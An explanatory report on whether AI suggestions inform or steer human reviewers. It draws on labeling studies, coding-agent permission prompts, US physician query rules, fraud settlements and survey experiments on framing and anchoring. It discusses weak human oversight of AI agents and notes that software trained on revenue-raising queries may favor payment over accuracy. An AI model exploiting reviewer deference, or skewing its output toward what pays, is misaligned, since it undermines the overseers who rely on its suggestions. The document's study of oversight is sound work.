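# When AI suggestions to human reviewers inform and when they steer

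## What does it mean for a suggestion to inform or to steer a reviewer?

Organisations that use AI systems often ask a person, called the reviewer or overseer, to check what the systems produce. Checking is hard work, and AI now helps with that too. A suggestion is anything an AI system shows the reviewer that bears on the answer, such as a verdict, a confidence score, reasons, evidence, a field already filled in, or even a question. A suggestion can inform the reviewer, making their answers track the facts better than they would without it. It can also steer the reviewer, moving their answers toward the suggested answer whether or not that answer is right.

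In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences from a chatbot were accurate, and built an AI assistant to help them. In one example, the assistant checks a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. It splits the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant part of a person's daily need. It reasons that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 grams of strawberries supply 58.8 mg. It marks both claims accurate and gives an overall verdict of "Accurate" with 95% confidence, a figure that comes from running the model 50 times and counting how many of the usable runs reached the same verdict. Below this, it shows three quotations from web pages, followed by the searches that found them.

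Any of these layers can be left out. Some raters saw only the search results, and others saw the results and the quotations. Other groups saw the verdict, with or without the reasoning and the confidence score, and one group read two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Other researchers have put the suggestion into the answer form itself. In this approach, called pre-annotation, an AI system fills in a label and a person accepts or corrects it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, highlighted the AI's proposed labels on the form before the annotator had chosen anything. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed annotators a table from a company report, told them which emissions figure an AI had supposedly read from it, and asked whether the figure was correct.

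### Who the reviewers are

Raters and annotators matter because their labels are used to train and test AI models. Many other reviewers also see AI suggestions. Beck and colleagues mention radiologists who review scans flagged by an AI, judges who consider algorithmic risk scores, and content moderators who look at posts a system has marked as hate speech.

Users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer and may stop to ask permission first, are a newer group of reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate is partly to be expected, but part of the gap may come from what users are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents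 damage users' files, found that approval prompts show the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so the user has very little information to judge it by.

### One suggestion can do both

A suggestion can both inform and steer a reviewer, since informing concerns accuracy and steering concerns the pull of the suggested answer. The suggestion in the strawberry example could do both. The first of its three quotations puts the vitamin C content of fresh strawberries at 5 to 50 mg per 100 grams and calls it highly variable. The assistant's figure of 58.8 mg, which comes from another source, is above that range, and at the bottom of the range 100 grams would cover only an eighth of the daily need. A rater who reads the quotations therefore has a reason to reconsider the second claim,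 which a rater who reads only the verdict and the 95% figure would miss.

A reviewer who checks the AI's suggestion and one who copies it give the same answer when the AI is right, so steering is visible only when the AI is wrong. In a hiring experiment reported by the University of Washington in *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose between job candidates alone, but followed the recommendations of a simulated, severely biased AI about 90% of the time. Mixed cases are probably more common. When Jain and colleagues showed raters both the AI's reasoning and its verdict, the raters did better than unaided raters on sentences where the verdict was right, and worse where it was wrong.

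### Anchoring, framing and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish several ways this pull can arise. Anchoring is the pull of a first value or answer on the judgment that follows. It is strongest when the first option is plausible, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, and most of a good model's output is plausible. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording alone. A reviewer might catch fewer mistakes when the form asks "Is this figure correct?" than when it asks "What is wrong with this figure?" Both effects can occur without AI, since a colleague's pencilled guess can anchor a reviewer and the wording of any questionnaire can influence the answers.

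Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with too little checking, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe people who rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information, a pattern that researchers had found in aviation before current AI systems existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit software, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a radiologist accepts the software's marking of a harmless shadow as a tumour. An error of omission is missing a problem that the software did not flag, as when a radiologist overlooks a real tumour because the software marked nothing on the scan. Errors of omission are easy to forget when designing a review process because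 the software seems to have made no suggestion, but a reviewer who expects flags takes the lack of one as a suggestion that nothing is wrong.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and obliges providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that the Act names no other psychological bias, such as anchoring or framing.

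### What agreement is worth

A second opinion is useful because it can differ from the first. For a yes/no question, it is easy to calculate how much is lost when the second opinion stops differing.

Suppose each item has two possible answers, the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 72% of the items (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 2% (0.1 × 0.2). With only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 74% of the items. When they agree, their answer is right about 97% of the time (0.72/0.74). If the reviewer copies the AI instead, they agree on every item, and their answer is right 90% of the time, the same as the AI alone.

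Reviewers can also copy some of the time. Here are the figures for 1,000 items, on which the AI makes 100 errors:

| What the reviewer does | Items agreed on | Agreed answer is right | AI errors caught | Reviewer's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every item alone | 740 | 97% | 80 | 80% |
| Copies the AI on a random half | 870 | 93% | 40 | 85% |
| Copies the AI on every item | 1,000 | 90% | 0 | 90% |

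As the reviewer checks less, agreement and the reviewer's own accuracy both rise. An organisation that watched only those two numbers would conclude that its review process was improving. In the bottom row, the suggestion meets both definitions. It has informed the reviewer, because 90% accuracy is better than 80%, and it has steered the reviewer completely.

The independent reviewer disagrees with the AI on 260 items, and the AI is right on 180 of them. Letting the reviewer overrule the AI every time would therefore make the results worse. But 80 of the AI's 100 errors are among the disagreements, so an organisation with time for a closer look can focus on those items.

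The 97% assumes that the reviewer's and the AI's errors are independent. In practice, people and models tend to get some of the same hard items wrong, and Jain and colleagues found that their raters' and AI's errors partly overlapped. If the reviewer and the AI had the same individual accuracies as before but were both wrong on 5% of the items, they would agree on 80% of them, and the agreed answer would be right about 94% of the time.

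### Steered labels as training data

Developers use human judgments to decide which outputs a model should produce more of. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model to do what its developers intend by first establishing good oversight, then using it to improve the model. If the model's own suggestions have steered the overseer, part of the human feedback is the model's earlier opinion.

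In the example above, the copied labels contain fewer errors than the independent ones (100 against 200), but all 100 are mistakes the model already makes. The independent reviewer approves only 20 of those mistakes. Training the model on the copied labels teaches it nothing new, because they only repeat its own output.

Collecting more labels does not fix this. If five independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, their majority answer will be right about 94% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI. If the reviewers all copy the AI, their majority answer will be right 90% of the time, however many of them there are. Real raters fall well short of full independence even without help. Those in the DeepMind study were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with five or six ratings per sentence. Five fully independent raters of that accuracy would have reached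 about 90%. Showing everyone the same suggestion adds another source of shared error. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators, the usual check on label quality, may overstate quality when all the annotators saw the same pre-annotation.

Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect using 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community health. Five people labeled each excerpt with themes from a list of 20. Some annotators worked unaided, and others saw labels proposed by OpenAI's GPT-4. Only 8% of GPT-4's labels had the support of all five unaided annotators, compared with 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. The same GPT-4 labels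 scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators' labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions in text form.

The content of the labels changed too. "Basing decisions on data" appeared as a motive for vaccination 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted labels. Because the task is subjective, these differences don't prove that the assisted labels were less accurate. Some annotators may have overlooked a theme and recognised it once they saw it suggested. But a developer who had only the assisted labels could not tell whether annotators had recognised a theme or deferred to the suggestion, and would report much better model performance.

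*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that a loop could follow, in which biased outputs shape human decisions and those decisions enter the text and feedback used to train the next model. None of these studies has followed a steered label through several generations of models. Schroeder and colleagues measured the first step, from the suggestion to the label.

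### The cost of withholding help

Hiding the AI's answer keeps it from steering reviewers, but can also lead to more wrong labels. In the DeepMind study, the AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters, so a company that relied on one unaided rater per sentence would get about twice as many wrong labels as one that used the AI alone.

An automated check can catch far more than human reviewers do. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and an automated check caught 89%. Of the 116 that the automated check missed, the testers stopped six. The testers may have been unusually careless, because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the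 figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Even with generous allowance for these caveats, a tired person clicking through prompts is a weak safeguard, however independent their judgment.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call the underlying problem a "dependency trap" in *Confirmation bias*. People want AI most in areas where expert human judgment is unreliable or hard to get, but they need that same judgment to know whether to trust the AI. Reviewers also tend to assume from the start that the system is competent, which makes it easier to defer to it.

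A model that is a better judge than reviewers overall can still be worse on some items, so always deferring to it isn't the answer. On the 280 sentences where the DeepMind model was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Raters who had learned from the other sentences to follow the model's verdict would have lost that advantage.

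## How do the rules on physician queries separate a fair question from a leading one?

Hospital staff were making suggestions to expert reviewers long before AI systems were, and their professional associations have spent 25 years working out which suggestions are fair. American hospitals employ coders, who turn a patient's record into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. Coders may not guess what a doctor meant. Bryant (2018), in *Physician Querying . . . Being Successful and Compliant*, gives the example of a note that reads "Na" with an upward arrow. The doctor may mean that the patient's sodium is too high (hypernatremia) or that a low sodium level is returning to normal. To find out, the coder sends a physician query, a request to clarify the medical record, and codes from the answer.

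The answer to a physician query often changes how much a hospital or insurer is paid. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, pays for a hospital stay according to the patient's diagnosis-related group, so a more serious diagnosis can mean a larger payment. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers run the coverage, the government pays insurers a set amount per member and raises it for members whose conditions are expensive to treat, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Independent Health to Pay Up To $98M* explains. According to the department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2021), filed in a lawsuit against a New York insurer, one code for chronic kidney disease brought the insurer an extra $2,236.54 in 2013, and one for an old heart attack brought $327.26 in 2014. The people who write queries therefore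 tend to work for organisations that gain from a particular answer.

### From a ban on forms to a professional standard

The government at first refused query forms altogether. In January 2001, the agency that ran Medicare told its outside reviewers to stop accepting them as part of the record. In the trade article *To query, or not to query?*, Dan Rode of the American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA), which represents coders, explains that officials feared some forms led doctors into "upcoding", or describing a more lucrative condition than the record supports. AHIMA would also have preferred complete notes from the start, but argued that coders who could not query doctors would have to work from incomplete information.

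Hospitals and AHIMA made their case at a meeting that July, according to *Query forms* (2001), and in October the agency reversed itself. *CMS issues memo on use of physician query forms* (2002) reported that the agency's reviewers could now consider a form that clarified the record and was consistent with the rest of it. If the form was leading or introduced new information, they had to refer the case to a physician. Bryant adds that the form should let the doctor specify the diagnosis, should not mention money, and should require more than a signature.

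Murphy, who used to direct the Association of Clinical Documentation Integrity Specialists (ACDIS), recalls in *Is a computer-generated nudge a query?* that agency officials "punted" the details to ACDIS and AHIMA. AHIMA published its first practice brief in 2001. According to Newhouser, in *A brief history of query practice briefs*, the 2008 edition extended the ban on mentioning money to quality scores and allowed yes/no questions only about whether a condition was present when the patient was admitted. ACDIS joined AHIMA for the 2013 edition, and each sent six representatives, Chapman (2013) reported in *Improving the Query Process*. That edition compared the coder to a lawyer in court, who may not lead a witness. Bryant's test for a leading query is whether it contains the expected answer, as in "The patient was dehydrated, correct?"

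Later editions loosened the rules on format. By 2016 coders could use a yes/no question to ask whether a doctor agreed with a pathologist's finding of cancer. The 2016 edition still preferred open-ended questions, but the current one does not, because answers to them can be hard to interpret. A multiple-choice query shows the doctor possible answers before the doctor has offered any, so the rules now have to govern which answers appear and how they look.

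### What the 2026 rules require

ACDIS and AHIMA published the current edition of *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* in August 2026. A draft they circulated in April listed the main changes since 2022, including new rules on repeated queries and on technology, and drew comments from nearly 200 individuals and groups, according to Hendren's *Note from the ACDIS Director* (2026).

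The title of a query must not hint at an answer. For example, a clinical documentation integrity (CDI) query can be titled "CDI provider query - respiratory status" but not "Query for acute hypoxic respiratory failure." A query also must not mention how an answer would affect payment, quality scores or the chance that an insurer will refuse the claim. Many doctors know roughly what a diagnosis is worth, so this rule can't remove the incentive, but it keeps the hospital from using the query to remind them.

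Every query must include the findings that prompted it, and the writer should cite where each one appears in the record. The writer may not interpret the findings. For example, the writer must report a heart rate of 120 as that number, not as "tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat), and may not call a hemoglobin of 10 "anemia". "Tachycardia" is already a conclusion, and a doctor who sees only that word has no number to judge it by. If a nurse or radiologist has already interpreted a finding in the record, the writer may quote that interpretation.

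Query writers may not choose or leave out findings or answer options in a way that could influence the doctor, which can amount to manipulation. They also may not add bold type, highlighting, arrows or color. If a laboratory report already showed an abnormal result in red, the red may stay.

The answer options must fit the findings. A query about a sodium level of 122, which is low, must not offer hypernatremia (high sodium) as an answer. An option that no doctor would pick makes a list look balanced without adding a real choice. The doctor must always be able to give a different answer, usually through "other, please specify". Including "unable to determine" is optional in most queries.

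Yes/no questions are for diagnoses and relationships already in the record. If a doctor wrote "pneumonia" on the third day, a coder may ask whether the patient had it on admission. If the record shows only a cough and a cloudy X-ray, the coder may not ask, "Does the patient have pneumonia?" but may offer pneumonia as one option in a multiple-choice query, as long as the findings support it.

Once a doctor has answered a query, staff may not repeat it to that doctor or a colleague in order to pressure them or get around the answer. New clinical information or an answer that needs more detail can justify a second query.

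The two versions below concern a patient with pneumonia who arrives at the emergency department short of breath. The findings come from a sample query by ACDIS and AHIMA, except for the second oxygen reading, which is invented to show the effect of leaving something out. A real leading query would probably break fewer rules at once than the leading version here.

| Part of the query | Leading version | Compliant version |
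|---|---|---|
| Title | Query for acute hypoxic respiratory failure | CDI provider query - respiratory status |
| Findings | Patient was tachypneic and **severely hypoxic (88%)**, with labored breathing. | Oxygen saturation 88% on room air; respiratory rate 24–32 (emergency record, date). Oxygen saturation 93% on room air one hour later (nursing note, date). Accessory muscle use, marked dyspnea (admission history, date). Respiratory therapy to keep saturation above 90% (orders, date). Admission diagnosis: pneumonia. |
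| Question | This diagnosis would raise the payment for the stay. Did the patient have acute hypoxic respiratory failure? | Please clarify the condition that you were monitoring and treating, based on your clinical judgment. |
| Answers | Yes (already selected); No | Acute hypoxic respiratory failure; Hypoxemia without acute respiratory failure; Other (please specify); Unable to determine |

Everything in the leading version could be true, and the patient may well have had respiratory failure (a dangerous inability to get enough oxygen into the blood). But a doctor who thought hard and left "Yes" in place would produce the same record as one who clicked through without thinking. The compliant version includes the 93% reading, which is a reason to hesitate, and offers a milder alternative, hypoxemia (low oxygen in the blood). It still names the diagnosis the hospital may be hoping for. In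 the original sample conversation, the coder offered no options, and the doctor supplied the words "acute hypoxic respiratory failure."

Queries can also challenge a diagnosis. In another sample query, a doctor has recorded acute respiratory failure, but the patient was breathing 12 times a minute without strain and had blood gases that don't suggest respiratory failure. The doctor can answer that the condition has been ruled out or that something else explains the findings. The doctor can also confirm the diagnosis, but this takes more work than withdrawing it because it requires documenting the type and further support.

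### When software asks the question

Software now generates many of these questions. Some programs prompt doctors while they write their notes, others search the record afterwards for missing diagnoses, and language models draft the text of queries. Hospitals and vendors call the results prompts, nudges, alerts or advisories. Under Section XI of the 2026 guidelines, a message is a query, whatever it is called, if it presents a doctor with a specific diagnosis or documentation option to consider for a specific patient's visit. A box that reads "Consider malnutrition" on one patient's chart is a query, but a reference page with the criteria for malnutrition, which doctors can open for any patient, is not. Staff who are unsure should treat the message as a query.

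This definition may be too broad because it seems to cover an alert that names sepsis in a particular patient. The 2026 exemption applies only to passive reference information, whereas Murphy points to an earlier paper by the two associations that exempted clinical alerts from the query rules. A sepsis warning is meant to get someone to the bedside, and nobody would expect it to list alternatives.

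ACDIS and AHIMA's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2022) already required AI-written queries to meet the same standard as those written by people. The doctor reads the same words whoever wrote them, and a weaker standard for software would let a hospital automate queries that its staff may not write. ACDIS and AHIMA also warn that a tool's settings, training data or design can favor payment over clinical accuracy. For example, a model trained on queries that raised revenue would probably write more like them, even if nobody asked it to.

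Software may not list the answer options in an order that steers the doctor, and templates may not pre-fill the answer. With a pre-filled answer, the doctor has to act only to disagree. If a doctor has rejected a diagnosis the software proposed and there are no new findings, an employee may not send a manual query just to override that answer.

The people who run the query process are accountable for every query that reaches a doctor, and they may not assume that a vendor's product follows the rules. They can have someone read each AI-written query before it goes out, or they can audit the output regularly. If they only audit, a doctor may receive a query that no person has read. The doctor remains legally accountable for the diagnosis. Murphy would also hold technology companies jointly liable for wrong diagnoses if their products bypass the query process.

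### Gaps in the rules

A query may offer a single named diagnosis plus "other". In one of ACDIS and AHIMA's samples, a patient with severe lung disease uses oxygen at home, and the options are "chronic respiratory failure" and another explanation, which the doctor must specify. Offering only one diagnosis is defensible if the findings support no others. But the rules forbid asking "Does the patient have chronic respiratory failure?" with yes and no as the answers, which also shows the doctor one diagnosis. Disagreeing takes one click in the forbidden version and a typed explanation in the permitted one, so the permitted query may be more leading for a doctor in a hurry. Adding "unable to determine" or "not clinically significant" would make it easier to disagree, but the rules don't require either option here.

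The query writer also decides which diagnoses the findings support. In the pneumonia example, a writer who thought hypoxemia alone was not a credible explanation could delete that option. To call this selective omission, an auditor would have to disagree with the writer's medical judgment.

The general rules allow answer options "in any order", but the technology section forbids an order that directs the doctor. The two are consistent if the general rule can be read as allowing any order that the writer did not choose to steer the doctor. Even then, AI systems often rank possible answers by probability. Putting the most probable diagnosis first both gives the doctor useful information and recommends an answer, and the guidelines don't settle how to treat it. It is also unclear why a person should have more freedom than a program to put the best-paid diagnosis first.

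The rule on repeated queries depends on intent and pattern, and intent is hard to prove. The technology section's test is whether any new clinical findings have appeared since the doctor's first answer, which is more practical because an auditor can check it from the record.

A larger gap in the rules concerns which questions hospitals ask. According to ACDIS and AHIMA, staff don't need to query every discrepancy and can skip one for "lack of business need". Suppose a hospital's records leave out 100 real diagnoses that would raise payment and include 100 unfounded ones that already do. The hospital sends neutral queries about the omissions only, and the doctors answer all of them correctly. The records now contain 100 errors instead of 200, but every remaining error raises the hospital's payment, even though no individual query was leading. ACDIS and AHIMA also encourage queries about doubtful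 diagnoses, but they don't set a ratio between those and queries about omissions.

A high volume of queries can have a similar effect. ACP Hospitalist's *Do documentation improvement queries help?* (2022), an article for hospital doctors, criticised programs that expect their staff to reach a set query rate, such as 35%. AI tools made this worse by flagging large numbers of "potential conditions" in every inpatient record, often with weak evidence. A doctor who doesn't reread the whole record after each query may confirm conditions the patient doesn't have.

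The guidelines are not legally binding, and the profession that writes queries also wrote them. One of the twelve people listed as chairs and authors is a medical doctor. The guidelines also protect hospitals. For instance, insurers are not supposed to refuse a claim solely because of a departure from the guidelines. Outsiders still rely on them. Livanta (2023), a contractor that reviews Medicare claims, described AHIMA's guidance as the industry standard, and the Justice Department has cited the 2008 edition in court.

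ACDIS and AHIMA cite no experiment in support of the rules, only earlier guidelines, coding manuals, ethical standards and professional papers. The rules are plausible, and survey researchers have tested similar wording choices on people other than doctors, but the guidelines contain no estimate of how many doctors would change their answer if, say, a query's title named a diagnosis.

### Two settlements over prompted diagnoses

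Enforcement cases show what prosecutors consider a leading query. In its 2021 complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Independent Health, an insurer in Buffalo, and its subsidiary DxID had searched old records for diagnoses and asked doctors to add them as much as a year after the visit. DxID allegedly used "leading and suggestive forms to nudge providers" and kept up to 20% of the additional revenue. Its chief executive allegedly wanted most requests to include chronic kidney disease, on the theory that "[p]retty much everyone over age 70" has some. According to the complaint, the process produced more than 125,000 diagnosis codes. Another insurer that used DxID refused to take part in this process.

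Independent Health and DxID denied all the allegations in a statement to Healthcare Dive. In December 2024 Independent Health agreed to pay up to $98 million, including a guaranteed $34.5 million, and DxID's chief executive agreed to pay another $2 million. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the companies admitted no liability and the government did not concede that its claims were unfounded. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

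The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022) alleges that Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and care provider, pressured doctors by repeatedly sending them proposed diagnoses they hadn't dealt with. According to the complaint, a doctor in Northern California who thought a diagnosis was invalid had to ask for the prompts to stop, and other employees reviewed the request. In Colorado, the complaint alleges, staff looked only for new diagnoses that would bring in more money, and a manager wrote that doctors should spend no more than a minute on each query. Kaiser had adopted AHIMA's standards in its own policies, which made it easier for the government to argue that Kaiser had broken them.

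Colorado's internal figures come closest to a measure of how doctors responded. The complaint alleges that in 2014, 10,900 queries led to 9,432 additions to medical records and $17.4 million in revenue. That acceptance rate of about 87% doesn't show how many of the doctors were steered. The queries informed the doctors if 87% of the patients had the suggested condition and the doctors picked out the right ones, but if only half of the patients had it, the doctors were approving many false diagnoses. To tell which happened, one would have to know the patients' true conditions or how doctors answered neutral queries.

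Kaiser said in 2022 that it was confident it had complied with the program's requirements. In January 2026 its affiliates agreed to pay $556 million, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* states that there had been no determination of liability. Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing and described the case as a dispute about documentation requirements, according to Associated Press' *Kaiser affiliates will pay $556M to settle a lawsuit alleging Medicare fraud* (2026). Under Medicare Advantage rules, a diagnosis from an outpatient visit counts only if it affected the patient's care at that visit, so a claim could be invalid even if the patient really had the condition the doctor added. A court finding against Kaiser would therefore not necessarily have shown that queries led its doctors to wrong diagnoses.

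### Where the comparison with AI review breaks down

The query rules are based on the assumption that the person answering knows more than the person asking. A doctor has examined the patient and can compare a query with what they saw. In one example from the Kaiser complaint, a physician assistant saw a patient about knee pain, received a prompt about malnutrition, and added the diagnosis, although the record of the visit described the patient as obese. The patient's primary care doctor had received a malnutrition prompt too, but wrote that the patient did not have it. If the government's account is right, the clinician who presumably knew the patient better resisted the suggestion.

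Many people who check AI output are closer to the physician assistant's position. The unaided raters in the study by Jain and colleagues were right less often than the AI they were helping to check. This weakens the case for the rule against interpretation. A doctor knows what an oxygen saturation of 88% means, but a rater who sees that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg of vitamin C may not know whether that is a lot. Without an explanation, the rater would answer independently of the AI but would be more likely to be wrong.

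Unlike a review of AI output, a query is about the patient, so its writer can usually keep a preferred diagnosis out of the title and the question. A person who reviews an AI's draft, label or proposed command has to see it. The closest match in the guidelines is a query that challenges a recorded diagnosis, where the doctor can confirm the diagnosis only by adding support for it. The same requirement could apply to reviewers of AI output, but they may have only what the AI provides, while a doctor can draw on memory or go back to the patient.

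When one AI system produces both an answer and the evidence for it, the same mistake can affect both. Suppose an AI concluded that the pneumonia patient had respiratory failure because it overlooked the 93% reading. If asked to list the relevant findings, it may well overlook that reading again. The reviewer would then get a neutral title, plain text and a source for every finding, but not the reading that might have changed their mind.

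## What does survey research show about wording, answer options and pre-filled answers?

Psychologists and survey researchers have run many experiments on the kinds of choices that the query rules govern. In most of them, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different version of the same question, and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is almost certainly due to the version of the question.

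### One question in two wordings

The best-known framing experiment concerns an imaginary disease that threatens to kill 600 people. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to choose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students had the same choice described in terms of deaths, between a program under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In the first group 72% chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% in the second. Preferences reversed in the same way among university faculty and physicians.

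The disease problem has no right answer, so it shows only that people are inconsistent. Another problem in the same paper shows people choosing the worse option. They made two choices, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it is $10 better whether they win or lose. When 86 other people were shown the combined odds and amounts, all of them chose the better pair. Users who approve a coding agent's commands one at a time may similarly miss problems that are visible only when the commands are viewed together.

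Changing a single verb can also change people's answers. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that Rugg published in 1941. When asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, 62% of Americans said "no", but only 46% said "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. (Other accounts give 75% and 54%, probably because they leave out people with no opinion.) Holleman (2006), in *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'*, concludes from later experiments that people hold similar attitudes under both wordings but translate them into different answers. Someone who mildly dislikes such speeches can say "no" to both allowing and forbidding them. A content moderator with mild doubts about a post might also answer "no" to both "Should we approve this?" and "Should we remove it?", so what happened to the post would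 depend on which question was on the form.

### Answer lists and the pull of "yes"

A list of answer options can influence people's answers even when it covers every possible answer. Klein and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. One group chose from a list that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's list ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a ...". Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours. People appear to treat the list as a guide to what is normal and place themselves on it. Similarly, reviewers could report fewer errors in an AI's draft if the options on their form stop at "3 or more" than if they stop at "20 or more".

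People also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. Some agree on impulse, and others want to be liked or to avoid an argument. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, cite one study that found more acquiescence in telephone interviews than in face-to-face ones, and another that found more with experienced interviewers. A reviewer who fills in a form on a screen has no interviewer to please, but agreeing may still take less effort than objecting.

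Researchers can detect agreement bias by giving half of a sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 60% of one group of reviewers agree that a summary is accurate, and 55% of a similar group agree that the same summary is inaccurate. The two figures add to 115%, so at least 15% of reviewers would have agreed with whichever statement they were shown.

Agreement bias can't explain Rugg's result. People who say "yes" to everything would favor a ban when the question uses "forbid" and oppose one when it uses "allow". Opposition to the speeches should therefore have been higher under "forbid", but it was lower. Reversing a question doesn't make it neutral, because the new wording may remove one bias and add another.

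### How far an anchor moves an estimate

Irrelevant numbers can influence people's estimates. In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched the researchers spin a wheel of fortune that gave a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

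Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, developed a way to measure such effects. They first asked a calibration group to estimate a set of quantities without any anchor. They then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other participants. The size of the effect is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

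An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the median estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36, so the median estimate rose by about 3.6 points for every ten points on the wheel.

The calibration group is an unassisted baseline. Without one, the index shows that two anchors pulled two groups' estimates apart, but not how far either group moved from what it would have said without an anchor. The index also doesn't measure accuracy. If the true percentage had been 45, the higher number on the wheel would have improved people's estimates by luck.

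A value in a question can improve judgments for other reasons too. In another experiment from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman asked people about 24 uncertain quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each, people gave a value they thought had a 10% chance of being too high, or one with a 10% chance of being too low. They were overconfident, because the events they had given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's median values and judged the odds. Their answers were closer to 50-50, averaging 34% for events that happened 26% of the time, so they were off by 8 percentage points instead of 14.

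### Which effects have replicated

Klein and colleagues retested 13 psychology findings with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 25 of them American. The table compares some of their results with those of the original studies. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers often treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

| Change to the question | Original *d* | *d* in the repeat | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
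|---|---|---|---|
| High or low anchor (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| "Allow" or "forbid" | 0.65 | 1.96 | 97% |
| Lives saved or lives lost | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| High or low list of answer options | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% |
| Order of two related questions | 0.16 | 0.30 | 36% |
| American flag in unrelated photos | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Faint banknotes behind the page | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

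Many samples had only about 100 people, too few to detect a moderate effect every time, so the 67% for answer lists doesn't indicate that the effect is weak. The anchoring figures are harder to compare because the original *d* is an average over 15 questions in a different design. The framing effect is real but about half as large as in the original study.

The two failures involved pictures that people had no reason to use in answering. They don't show that highlighting an answer is harmless because, unlike a highlight, the flag and the banknotes didn't mark one of the options. Results varied little between American and foreign samples or between laboratory and online ones, but that may not hold for every wording effect. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) uses differences in cultural values to explain why one wording effect did not generalise.

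### When the form already contains an answer

Pre-filled survey answers are probably the closest parallel to an AI suggestion. In panel surveys, interviewers question the same people repeatedly, and memory slips or differences in phrasing can show changes that never happened. For example, someone who describes the same job in two ways may appear to have changed jobs. To prevent this, interviewers can remind people of what they said last time, which is called dependent interviewing.

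The reminder can come before or after the new answer. In proactive dependent interviewing, the interviewer first says that the person was working as a pharmacist last time and asks whether that is still so. If it is, the interviewer can skip the other questions about the job. In reactive dependent interviewing, the person answers first, and the interviewer mentions the earlier answer only if the two conflict. This takes longer, but it produces an answer that the reminder could not have influenced. It still misses a mistake that the person repeats from last year, because the two answers do not conflict.

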